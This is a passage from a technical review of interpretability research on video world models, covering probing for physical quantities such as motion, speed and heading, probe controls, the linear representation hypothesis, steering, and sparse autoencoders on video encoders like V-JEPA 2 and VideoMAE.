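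IntPhys2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) use stricter scoring than ordinary accuracy. IntPhys2 groups clips into scenes of four, two possible and two impossible. A scene counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random ratings achieve one time in six. MVP pairs similar-looking clips that have opposite answers, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe gets both right, which coin flips achieve one time in four. A score of 48% on either benchmark is therefore well above chance and can't be compared with the 85–95% on IntPhys. The table gives each model's percentage at its best layer.

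| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
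| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

VideoMAE ranks last of the six models on IntPhys2 with a linear probe but first with an attention probe. On MVP, LTX-Video ranks first with a linear probe and last with an attention probe. A ranking of models by how much physics they encode therefore partly reflects how well each model suits the chosen probe.

The MLP's large gain on MVP also shows that much of the information survives averaging, but in a form that a linear probe can't read. The attention probe does better still, but it has more capacity as well as access to separate tokens, and Punzo and colleagues caution against attributing its lead to timing alone.

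They retrained the attention probe with shuffled labels to check whether it was flexible enough to score well on anything, and V-JEPA's MVP score fell from 95% to 10%. But no probe trained on meaningless labels could do well on new clips, so this rules out little more than leaks between training and test data. Running the same probe on an untrained network would be more informative, because it would show how much of the physics the probe can learn on its own.

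The study's results match Joseph and colleagues' finding that early layers are the weakest. It sampled only four depths per model, too few to confirm a jump one third of the way through the network. It also doesn't clearly reproduce the decline towards the output, since V-JEPA 2's linear probes do best at the last layer on both benchmarks.

### Does the score depend on motion?

A probe can score well on a question about motion without using motion. To test for this, Punzo and colleagues kept the trained probes fixed and altered the test clips, either shuffling the frames or repeating one random frame for the whole clip. With the attention probe on MVP, V-JEPA's score drops from 95% to 72% on shuffled clips and to 11% on single frames. On IntPhys2, single frames lower every model's score, but shuffling does not lower V-JEPA 2.1's score with either the linear or the attention probe.

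A drop in score on shuffled clips is harder to interpret than no drop, because the probes never saw shuffled clips in training and may fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. If the score doesn't drop, the probe can't have needed the frame order. V-JEPA 2.1's attention probe gets 61% of IntPhys2 scenes right in this comparison, evidently from cues that don't depend on frame order. One such cue would be an object that is present in some frames and missing from others. The test set has only 51 scenes and the comparison comes from one training run, so it could have missed a small effect of order.

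*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares V-JEPA 2.1 with SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned still images. SigLIP processes each frame separately, so none of its tokens can contain information about movement. The paper tests whether a linear probe can tell leftward from rightward motion, using real clips and their mirror images. The probe reached 98.8% accuracy on V-JEPA and 97.4% on SigLIP. It can succeed without motion information because the object's position at the first time step is enough to solve the task. Presumably, objects that move right tend to start on the left.

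The 98.8% figure is therefore not evidence that V-JEPA represents direction of motion, although the model may well do so. This shortcut is less likely to work on Joseph and colleagues' rolling-ball clips, because their program chose starting positions at random for every direction and speed.

Better test items separate the two encoders. The probe distinguishes a clip from its reversal with 80.8% accuracy on V-JEPA and 65.3% on SigLIP, and normal from half speed with 81.2% and 73.5%. Kim and colleagues also built items that show two copies of the same clip, one above the other, and the probe has to identify which copy is running faster or whether their speeds match. Both copies have the same content, so appearance helps little. The probe reaches 86.7% on V-JEPA and 36.4% on SigLIP, where chance is 33.3%. Speed is linearly readable from V-JEPA in both speed tests, but only the two-copy test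 shows that V-JEPA has something a still-image encoder lacks.

### When the scene is too clean

The ball videos show one object on a plain floor under a fixed camera. *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows that in scenes like this, almost any representation can appear to encode physics.

In Mehta and Baviskar's simulation, a puck hits a box of unknown mass and friction twice, at known speeds, and the video shows how far the box slides each time. A third clip stops at the moment of contact, and a linear readout on frozen features must then predict how far the box will slide. The box's appearance is unrelated to its mass and friction, so the readout needs the two earlier slides. To confirm that it uses them, Mehta and Baviskar replaced the earlier clips with clips of a different box, which no longer improved the prediction.

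With a fixed camera, V-JEPA 2 reaches an R² of 0.995, compared with 0.996 for raw pixels and 0.977 for a vision transformer with random weights. All three scores are high because, when the camera doesn't move, the distance the box slides is a fixed pattern of pixel positions, and nearly any transformation of the picture preserves that pattern.

Mehta and Baviskar then changed the camera position, lighting, floor colour and background objects from clip to clip. V-JEPA 2 still reaches 0.974, VideoMAE 0.912 and raw pixels 0.861. The random network falls to 0.476, slightly below the 0.514 for a readout given only the puck's speed. They also used the readout to choose a push speed that would slide the box to a target. With V-JEPA 2, the box misses the target by 4.0 millimetres. With the random network, it misses by 19.6 millimetres, about as much as with a readout that ignores the box.

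This is good evidence that V-JEPA 2's training made the physics easier to read out. VideoMAE's result is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting successive frames, with no learning, scores 0.944. An untrained network is too easy to beat as the only control for video, so studies should also compare against simple frame differences.

The same study shows that probe scores can depend heavily on how frames are combined. In the clean scene, a probe for friction on the random network scores 0.361 when it gets the average over frames and 0.672 when it gets the frames side by side. With averaged frames, the same probe scores only 0.390 on VC-1, an encoder trained on video for robotics. Two papers could rank these encoders in opposite orders if one averaged the frames and the other didn't.

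Mehta and Baviskar also deleted directions from the representations until no linear probe could read mass, then refitted the readout. With raw pixels, this lowered R² by 0.001 in the clean scene and by 0.350 in the varied one. In the clean scene, the readout can get the same answer from the position of the box in every frame. How much a readout depends on a decodable property therefore varies with what other information the scene provides. The experiment shows what an added linear readout relies on, but not what V-JEPA 2's own later layers do.

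They advise testing the benchmark before testing any model. In their earlier benchmark, 13 of 20 combinations of task and physical property had practically no effect on the simulated outcome, so those combinations could not show whether a model was sensitive to the property. They also found that their code had loaded random networks in place of missing checkpoints. As a result, one column of results, supposedly for a physics-aware world model, came from random features, and readers could not have detected this from the table.

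### Two game simulators

The models discussed so far are mostly encoders. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models that simulate Atari games: IRIS, which predicts discrete tokens, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by diffusion. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory, and trained linear and MLP probes at every layer.

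In Breakout, a linear probe reads the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. Scores for the vertical position are lower, at 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, both models score 0.97 or more for the ball. The best scores are similar for IRIS, which is discrete, and DIAMOND, which is continuous, but they vary differently across layers. In IRIS, the Breakout score barely changes. The tokenizer, which encodes one frame at a time, already reaches 0.83, and the transformer adds only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the Breakout score peaks at the narrowest point of the U-Net. At one later stage, a linear probe falls to −0.27 while an MLP probe still reaches 0.91, so a researcher using only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the position had been lost there.

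In Zhang's controls, probes on raw pixels reach an R² above 0.99 for the paddle and the score in Breakout, so the near-perfect probe results for those two are not evidence about either model. For the ball's horizontal position, the baseline probes seem to overfit badly. Raw pixels score −1.31, a random model scores −1.21, and shuffled labels score −0.51, whereas a well-regularised probe on shuffled labels should score about 0. A fairer pixel baseline might do much better, so the trained models' large lead may be exaggerated.

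Zhang also tried to show that IRIS uses the information that the probes decode. At layer 5, Zhang moved the activations along the probe's weight vector by increasing amounts and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Larger moves produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

This is weak confirmation, because pushing activations further in almost any direction will change the output more, and Zhang reports no random direction for comparison. Zhang also measures how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved in the predicted frame. The paper probes both IRIS and DIAMOND but reports these shifts only for IRIS.

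### Readable and unused

Kim and colleagues traced speed information from a video encoder to an answer in words. They attached V-JEPA 2.1 to a language model and trained the combination in the usual way, on captions and questions about videos. On the items with two copies of a clip, a linear probe reads the relative speed with 86.7% accuracy from the encoder, 83.5% from the connecting layers, and about 50% from inside the language model just before the answer. The answer is right 33.7% of the time, which is chance. Speed information therefore passes a demanding control test in the encoder, but the full system does not use it to answer.

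Kim and colleagues then added training questions whose answers depended on reversing, mirroring or changing the speed of a clip. With the same frozen encoder, the model now answered 92.8% of questions correctly. In the fully trained version, they removed eight directions associated with speed from every visual token. Accuracy on new combinations of speed change and reversal fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing a random subspace that carried as much of the signal lowered it only to 97.2%. In the model without the extra training, removing those eight directions along with 16 others did not change accuracy on speed questions, because it was already at chance.

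That result meets the intervention test, but it didn't come from the probe. Kim and colleagues took the eight directions from the average change in the tokens when a clip plays at twice the speed, and they could check the language model's answers. An encoder by itself has no such output. When Joseph and colleagues altered motion direction inside V-JEPA 2, they confirmed the change with another probe.

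In robot control, a probe can do well on a few unfamiliar tasks but fail on a larger set. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, trained an MLP probe to recover a simulated robot's action from video features. With frozen V-JEPA 2 features, the probe's R² was 0.449 on four tasks it hadn't seen, but −0.006 on all 26 held-out tasks, no better than a constant guess. With VideoMAE, R² fell from 0.472 to −0.186. The four-task results alone would suggest that both encoders represent actions fairly well.

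Fine-tuning V-JEPA 2 to predict actions raises the four-task score to 0.863. The same fine-tuning with actions shuffled among the transitions gives only 0.184, so the gain depends on matching each movement to the right action. To test whether such features help a robot, Yeom and colleagues then trained π0.5 with an added objective of matching a chosen encoder's features, and ran the trained model on control tasks.

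When objects were moved to new positions in a set of long tasks, success rose from 8% to 23% with the fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 as the target, compared with 14% for an untrained encoder. Across all the altered conditions, the added objective made no clear difference (67.5% success with it, 68.7% without). On the standard tasks, the policy trained towards V-JEPA 2 succeeded 90.2% of the time, while one trained towards Web-DINO, an image encoder whose features score about zero on the action probe, succeeded 93.5% of the time. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but they give no reason to choose a robot's encoder by its probe score.

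Probing passes the running test on every kind of model here, including diffusion models, but it passes the control test only for particular properties and datasets. The best cases are V-JEPA 2's prediction of sliding distance under a changing camera and V-JEPA 2.1's relative speed in paired playback. Both are strong because the scenes or clips were built to rule out shortcuts. Probing alone can't pass the intervention test because it doesn't change anything in the model, and the one attempt to use probe weights on a world model's own predictions had no random control. No probe result here passes the rollout test.

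## Is a physical quantity a direction in activation space?

When a linear probe predicts a property well, the property varies along one direction in activation space, at least on the test clips. SAEs and steering depend on a stronger claim, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that the network represents each property as its own direction and forms an activation by adding these directions together. This may not hold for a rolling ball's heading, the angle at which it moves across the picture, because headings wrap around at 360°.

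### What the hypothesis claims

Written out, the hypothesis is

$$x \approx b + \sum_i s_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for property $i$, $s_i$ is the amount of that property in the current input, and $b$ is a constant. An SAE's decoder computes the same kind of sum, with the added assumption that nearly all the amounts are zero on any one input. Steering along $v_i$ assumes that a researcher can raise $s_i$ alone and that later layers will respond as if the property itself had increased. If a property needs several directions at once, no single SAE entry stands for it, and adding one vector changes only part of it.

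*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out others that are. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, exact feature and dataset whenever they claim that a feature is a direction.

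How well a linear probe works can depend on exactly which feature it looks for. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white disc were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the disc belongs to the current player or the opponent were right 99% of the time.

In Park and colleagues' causal version, inputs that differ only in one property have representations that differ within a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the property, and adding a vector can change it. They proved that these three claims can be unified under a suitable choice of geometry, but only for the last layer of a language model, where the model compares its vector with each vocabulary entry. V-JEPA 2 has no vocabulary and no such layer, so a good probe score there doesn't guarantee that steering will work. *Do vision models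 know that three is three?* (2026) similarly argues that a flat boundary may separate two classes in a vision model even when no consistent direction turns one into the other.

A poor linear score also doesn't mean the information is missing, as the probes on DIAMOND showed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) deliberately produced the same effect in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* by passing the exact state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear transformation.

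### An angle in a sparse dictionary

Suppose a network stores a heading $\theta$ as a point on a circle:

$$x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

This code keeps 359° next to 1°, and a linear probe with two outputs, sine and cosine, reads the heading perfectly.

Now suppose an SAE has $N$ entries for this circle, evenly spaced and of length 1, and may use only one at a time. The nearest entry differs from the true heading by some angle $\delta$ between $-\pi/N$ and $\pi/N$. The best strength for that entry is $\cos\delta$, which leaves an error of squared length $\sin^2\delta$. If all headings are equally common, the mean error is

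$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N} \sin^2\delta \, d\delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}$$

Every point has length 1 and the points average to zero, so this error is also the share of the variance that the SAE does not explain. It is about 5% for $N = 8$ and 0.3% for $N = 32$. Doubling the number of entries cuts the error to about a quarter.

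The SAE with 32 entries is almost perfect by the usual measure of reconstruction, but each entry is active only for headings within an arc of 11.25°. A researcher looking at the clips that activate an entry would label it "moving roughly right" or "moving up and slightly left", and no single entry would represent heading itself. To recover the variable, the researcher would have to notice that the 32 entries belong together and put them in order.

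If two entries can be active at once, four entries pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every heading exactly, because any heading is a mixture of two neighbours. This dictionary is compact, and its entries have a clear meaning together. However, the standard sparsity penalty increases with the total strength of the active entries, which favours a larger dictionary. A heading of 45° needs two strengths of 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a single entry pointing at 45° needs a strength of only 1. Averaged over all headings, the total strength is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ with four entries and falls towards 1 as the dictionary grows. Training can therefore reduce its loss by dividing the circle more finely, even after reconstruction is exact.

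Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ran this experiment with ReLU SAEs and the standard penalty in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a circle, along which a network represents the values of one property. Their SAEs covered the circle with more and more entries, each spanning a narrower arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of entries were used on the circle.

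Those entries are then unavailable for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million entries on data where the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature is either present or absent. In the worst case, the SAE found only 3 million features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs didn't tile the shape, and adding entries soon stopped improving the loss. An SAE might therefore use fewer entries on velocity stored as an arrow whose length is speed than on heading stored on a circle of fixed size.

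The type of SAE also affects which concepts it can recover. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a ReLU SAE assumes that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. A top-k SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. That assumption fails for a scene with a heading, which needs two dimensions, and a cup that is either present or absent, which needs one.

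### Curved features in language models

Language models also have curved features. Lee and colleagues list circles for the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions in three other models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found smooth curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures, days and colours in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

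They also showed that these shapes affect the model's output. When they gradually moved the model's activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the next words changed smoothly. The same held for tasks such as naming a colour from its hex code.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer and counted how many entries each needed to reconstruct one of these shapes. The number was well above the dimension of the space the shape occupies. The SAEs spread each shape over many overlapping, partly redundant entries, rather than giving it a compact group of entries, like the four arrows above, or cutting it into separate pieces. In the shape for calendar years, some entries are active for every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carry information about the decade.

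This may explain some of the disappointing results on text. Features can tile a circle in many equally good ways, so two training runs can produce different features without either being wrong. And if a feature covers only one patch of a curved surface, strengthening it pushes the activation off the surface instead of along it.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped the entries by modelling which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The method recovered the groups for temperature and colour without labels, and found a new one for imprecision in scientific measurements. The more obvious approach, comparing the entries' directions, didn't work. They call the grouping a workaround, because many entries respond to more than one concept.

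Curvature alone therefore doesn't separate video models from text models. They may differ in how often curved features occur. Most sentences don't mention a day of the week, but every moving object has a heading. Frequency matters because, in Michaud and colleagues' analysis, the common manifolds are the ones that use up the dictionary's entries.

### Why one vector can't set a heading

On the circle above, take a ball moving right, at (1, 0), and add $\alpha$ times the vector for "up":

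$$x' = (1, \alpha), \qquad \theta' = \arctan\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the new heading is 45°. With $\alpha = 10$ it is 84°, but the vector is now ten times longer than any the network normally produces. The heading never reaches 90°, however large $\alpha$ is. A ball moving down, at (0, −1), keeps its heading until $\alpha$ passes 1, then flips to up. So a single vector can reverse motion along its own axis but can't turn an arbitrary heading into a chosen one.

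Setting a heading requires overwriting both coordinates. If V-JEPA 2 stored heading as a plain circle, two dimensions would be enough.

### The ring in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues did find a ring. For each unit in the feed-forward layers, they fitted the activation to the ball's heading:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c \cos\theta + \beta_s \sin\theta$$

The fitted curve has one peak, which is the unit's preferred heading. At layer 8 of the smallest model tested, about where heading becomes readable, most units follow this kind of curve closely, and their preferred headings form a ring covering the full 360°. At layer 0 the tuning is disorganised. Speed has no similar ring. Joseph and colleagues compare the pattern to the primate visual cortex, where neurons with different preferred directions jointly represent motion. The clips contain only eight headings, 45° apart, so they can't reveal units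 with much narrower tuning.

But overwriting the ring's two dimensions did not effectively change the heading that a probe decoded. Joseph and colleagues therefore estimated how many dimensions the model uses for heading by repeatedly removing probe directions, as they had in their comparison with plausibility. Each probe had two outputs, the sine and cosine of the heading. At the depth where heading becomes readable, the probes failed after roughly 40 to 50 directions were removed, and near the output after up to 80. Probes for plausibility failed after about 20.

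They then used these probes to steer the model. They projected an activation onto the subspace that the probes span, solved for the coordinates at which every probe would give the target heading, and replaced the original activation with the result. They report an error of under 0.5° when using all the probes at layer 8, but over 80° when using only one. In the experiment they describe in detail, the unedited clips were 82.9° from the target on average, so an error of 80° means the edit had almost no effect.

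Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where one direction can control whether a model refuses a request. Refusal is close to a yes-or-no property, while a heading is an angle, so the days of the week, which also repeat in a cycle, would be a fairer comparison. A circular shape doesn't explain the whole result, though, because each of their probes has two outputs. Even a single-probe edit therefore changes two dimensions, which would have been enough for a plain circle.

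### Does repeated removal count dimensions?

The conclusion that heading needs dozens of dimensions depends on what repeated removal counts. Suppose two units both carry the same number $s$, and the second has four times the noise variance. The best probe weights them 4 to 1. Removing that direction leaves the combination

$$x_1 - 4x_2 = -3s + \text{noise}$$

which still contains $s$, so a second probe can succeed. The procedure counts two directions for one number.

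Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, turned this kind of objection into a proof, with Joseph and colleagues' study as their main target. In their simplest case, a number $S$ and an unrelated number $N$ appear in the activation as

$$x = (S + aN,\; N)$$

A single linear readout, $x_1 - a x_2$, recovers $S$ exactly for any $a$. When $a = 0$, removing one direction erases $S$ completely. For any other $a$, the remaining direction contains $aS + (1 + a^2)N$, which still depends on $S$, so an exact version of the procedure counts two directions. Changing $a$ only changes the coordinates. Apart from rescaling, a network's next layer could undo this change with its own weights, so two networks could behave identically and get different counts.

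Jin and colleagues also ran the published procedure, including its stopping rule, on a simulated angle. In both versions of the data, $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, two dimensions contain all the information about the angle. The procedure accepted one probe in each of the 20 runs with $a = 0$. With $a = 1$, it accepted 5.75 on average, and two runs reached the limit of eight. They then changed the coordinates of real V-JEPA 2 features without losing information. The first probe's predictions stayed the same, but the results of the later steps changed.

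The number of directions also varies within Joseph and colleagues' paper. Their main text gives 40 to 50 for heading, but their comparison with plausibility used 136 at layer 8. This may be partly because they end the sequence of directions at an R² of 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another. For plausibility, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) estimates that two or three directions dominate, while Joseph and colleagues count about 20.

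The number of directions a researcher must remove to erase a quantity is also a poor guide to how many they must change to alter it. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, describes an experiment on LeWorldModel, a latent-prediction model with 15 million parameters. A probe lost the horizontal position of a simulated arm only after about 21 directions were removed, yet adding one vector moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels, as measured by a trained readout. The test used only ten frames, so it serves only as a counterexample.

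The same experiment failed to move a block independently of the arm that pushes it. Every edit that shifted the block shifted the arm by nearly as much. In the training data the block moves only when the arm does, so the model may not have learned separate directions for them.

Jin and colleagues accept that their criticism does not undermine the ring and steering results. They argue against treating the count as the number of dimensions heading has. It is safer to conclude that V-JEPA 2 spreads heading over many correlated directions, some of which may be redundant.

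### A probe's reading or the model's own prediction

Joseph and colleagues' figure of under 0.5° is weak evidence if the probes that define an edit also judge it, because the edit is calculated to make those probes give the target. Their stricter test uses a separate probe, trained only on held-out clips. That probe's error falls from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 steering probes, but stays above 50° with one to five. The drop with 20 probes is evidence that the edit changes more than the readings of the probes used to make it.

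However, the held-out probe reads the edited activations at the same layer, so this test doesn't show how the edit affects the rest of the network. Suppose 20 units carry the same heading and the held-out probe averages them. Overwriting one unit moves the average only a twentieth of the way to the new heading, even if later layers rely on that unit alone. The need for many directions therefore shows how many a researcher must edit to change a new probe's output, which may not be how many V-JEPA 2 uses.

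V-JEPA 2's own predictor could provide a better intervention test, because it would show the effect on the model's own prediction. Researchers could change the ball's heading in the encoder's activations, let the predictor fill in the later frames, and check where it places the ball.

The plausibility paper has the same weakness. Adding its vector drives the probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting it drives the probability to 0. That probability must come from a classifier added to the encoder. Moving an activation along a probe's weights raises that probe's score by simple arithmetic:

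$$w^\top(x + \alpha w) = w^\top x + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

An ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, makes a stronger causal claim. It uses 400 artificial clips with eight headings to find a subspace related to heading in V-JEPA 2, then removes that subspace at layer 7. This has 43 times the effect of removing random directions. The ratio is 5.3 on real videos and 54 on a larger V-JEPA 2. Zhang's shifts along a probe's weights in IRIS lacked this comparison with random directions.

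The results fit a redundant code for heading. A subspace with an alignment score of only 0.35 still retains 99% of the causal effect, which would be surprising if heading lay in one small, fixed set of directions. The paper also reports that heading occupies 57% of V-JEPA 2's 1,024 latent dimensions. That figure probably counts individual coordinates, because the method starts with a probe that selects them one by one. A single direction can have non-zero weights on hundreds of coordinates, so the 57% figure is consistent with a count of 40 to 50 directions. As in the other V-JEPA 2 studies, the evidence doesn't show a ball moving differently in a prediction.

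In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion transformers, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They added noise to simulated clips with known physics and trained linear probes on the models' activations during one denoising step. At the highest noise level, the probes could read basic motion from the activations, while probes on the models' input performed at chance. Linear probes could also read gravity from the activations, although they could recover little of it from the clean compressed video.

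The information is concentrated in the tokens around the moving object. These make up 1–2% of all tokens, but a probe on their average performs better than a probe on the average of all tokens. A probe can also read speed from the tokens of a single time step, although calculating speed requires several time steps. The models therefore seem to combine information across the clip and store the result in the tokens around the object.

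Kneifl and colleagues then added a probe's weights to the activations, and the ball in the generated video rolled the opposite way. This is direct evidence that a direction found by a probe can control a physical quantity in a model's output. But reversing the motion is the easiest case, because left and right are opposite ends of one axis. Turning rightward motion upward would be a harder test. The steering probe also takes the activations at full resolution, without averaging over tokens, so its weight vector can hold a different pattern at each place in the clip. The result therefore doesn't show that one direction, shared by all tokens, represents "left".

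Joseph and colleagues cite one model that seems easier to steer, Walrus, a transformer trained on numerical simulations of physical systems such as fluids, not on video. They say researchers have found low-dimensional edits to its activations that correspond to recognisable physical phenomena. They suggest that the training data and objective determine whether a model has compact physical variables. The type of property may also explain the difference. A phenomenon can be weaker or stronger, which suits a single direction, while a heading has no zero or maximum. A fair comparison would steer the same kind of quantity in both models.

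### A world model trained to be sparse

SAEs look for sparse structure in models that weren't trained to have it. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) builds sparsity into a latent-prediction model for planning. Its argument starts from an extreme version of the tiled circle. If a code has one entry for every small region of possible states and exactly one entry is active, then an action moves the activity from one entry to another, which is a linear operation however complicated the physics. The drawback is that the code must be large to be accurate. With $N$ entries and $d$ state variables, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes 4 times as many entries for two variables and 64 times as many for six.

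LpWM uses a looser version. A ReLU at the end of the encoder produces exact zeros, and an added loss pushes the values towards a distribution with many zeros. In most versions, between 30% and 65% of the units are active at a time, a far larger share than in a typical SAE.

Kuang and colleagues tested a model on a dot moving through a square whose zones push it with different forces. They compared which units were active at 400 positions. The active sets were similar within a zone and changed sharply at its borders, even when all the zones looked the same. A linear probe given only the on-off pattern identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy. The dot's position was easier to read from the strengths of the active units than from this pattern. In this model, the set of active units indicates the regime, meaning the rules currently governing the motion, and the units' strengths encode the continuous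 state within it.

This is close to what an SAE assumes, but it didn't carry over automatically to a robot arm moving a cube. A useful regime change there would be the moment of contact, but changes in the set of active units followed the arm's motion (correlation 0.87) and hardly followed contact at all (0.05). Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that rewards keeping the same units active from frame to frame. The correlation with arm motion fell to 0.40, and that with contact rose to 0.61. Planning success didn't change, so the task didn't require the more readable code.

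Sparsity helped planning in some cases. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, LpWM with a simple network as its predictor had a success rate 24 to 57 percentage points higher than LeWorldModel, its dense counterpart. With a transformer predictor, the two performed about equally. The evidence that active units mark regimes still comes from probes and correlations. To test whether the model uses the code that way, one could switch the active set from one zone's pattern to another's and check whether the predicted motion then matches the other zone's forces.

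## Sparse autoencoders on video: features and time

Kuang and colleagues added a loss to their sparse world model to keep the same units active from frame to frame. An SAE trained on an existing video encoder normally has no such loss, and its features can switch on and off while the scene barely changes. If a "cup" feature switches off and on while a cup sits still, a researcher can't use it to follow the cup through the clip or to edit the cup consistently.

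### Patches treated as separate items

For each clip, a video encoder outputs a vector $x_{t,p}$ for every patch position $p$ at every time step $t$. The usual way to train an SAE on these vectors is to put them all in one list. The reconstruction loss is then a plain sum,

$$L = \sum_t \sum_p \lVert x_{t,p} - \hat{x}_{t,p} \rVert_2^2$$

which stays the same in whatever order the vectors come. Training therefore gives the SAE no information about which patches are neighbours in space or follow each other in time.

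In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) describe the spatial side of this problem. In vision-language models, a standard SAE's feature for one concept often covers disconnected regions of an image. Liao et al. address this by grouping image patches during training.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) studied the temporal side of video SAEs in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained top-k SAEs on VideoMAE and on DINOv2, which learned from still images and processes each frame separately. For each clip, DINOv2 produces 4,096 vectors (16 frames of 256 patches) and VideoMAE produces 1,568 (8 time steps of 196 patches). Each SAE has 6,144 features, of which 64 are active on any one patch.

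The clips come from two datasets. Something-Something v2 shows hands manipulating objects, mostly in front of a fixed camera, and labels each clip with one of 174 templates such as "Pushing [something] from left to right". Kinetics-400 covers 400 kinds of action in more varied scenes, with more camera movement.

Dokme and Vishwanath measure temporal coherence by the correlation between a feature's strength in one frame and its strength in the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation. For a feature with strengths $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and mean $\bar{c}$, the standard formula is

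$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (c_t - \bar{c})(c_{t+1} - \bar{c})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - \bar{c})^2}$$

Over 16 frames, a feature that is on for the first eight and off for the last eight scores 0.81, while one that switches between on and off every frame scores −0.94. A feature with constant strength has an undefined score because both sums are zero.

On Something-Something v2, DINOv2's activations average 0.435 and the SAE's features average 0.277, which is 36% lower. In practice, a feature for a hand pushing an object may be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6.

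### How the top-k rule makes features flicker

Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the drop to the top-k rule. Take an SAE that keeps only two features per patch, and suppose the encoder gives three features these scores in successive frames:

| Feature | Score, frame 1 | Strength, frame 1 | Score, frame 2 | Strength, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Cup | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 0 |
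| Table edge | 2.00 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

No score changes by more than 0.03, yet the cup feature drops from 2.02 to zero and the table-edge feature jumps from zero to 2.01. The hand feature stays active in both frames because its score is far above the cut-off. With $k = 64$, the features most likely to switch on or off this way are those ranked close to 64th. A ReLU SAE has less of this problem because its features fade to zero before they switch off.

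This mechanism must operate to some extent, but the evidence that it explains the whole drop is incomplete. With the same rule, coherence reaches 0.75 at layer 3 of the encoder, so the amount of flicker also depends on the activations. Dokme and Vishwanath tried sparsemax, a smoother rule whose features don't jump. It kept at most about 20 features active on average, and its reconstructions had an R² of −0.32, worse than always predicting the average activation. They therefore had no smooth SAE of comparable quality for comparison.

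Part of the drop would also occur in any sparse code. Suppose a normally distributed quantity has a correlation of 0.435 between successive frames, and someone records only whether it is in its top 1%, about the share of patches on which an average feature is active here. The on-off record has a correlation of about 0.09 between successive frames, even though it depends only on the quantity and no features compete to be active. SAE features aren't simple thresholds, but the calculation shows that raw activations are an unfair baseline. An SAE with random directions and equal sparsity would be fairer.

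The 0.435 and 0.277 figures also both come from DINOv2, which never combines information across frames. VideoMAE does combine it, and the contrastive training described below hardly changes how well a classifier performs on VideoMAE's features. Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that VideoMAE's own training already makes its features coherent. Their evidence for serious flicker is therefore strongest for an image encoder applied to video.

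### How many features a patch needs

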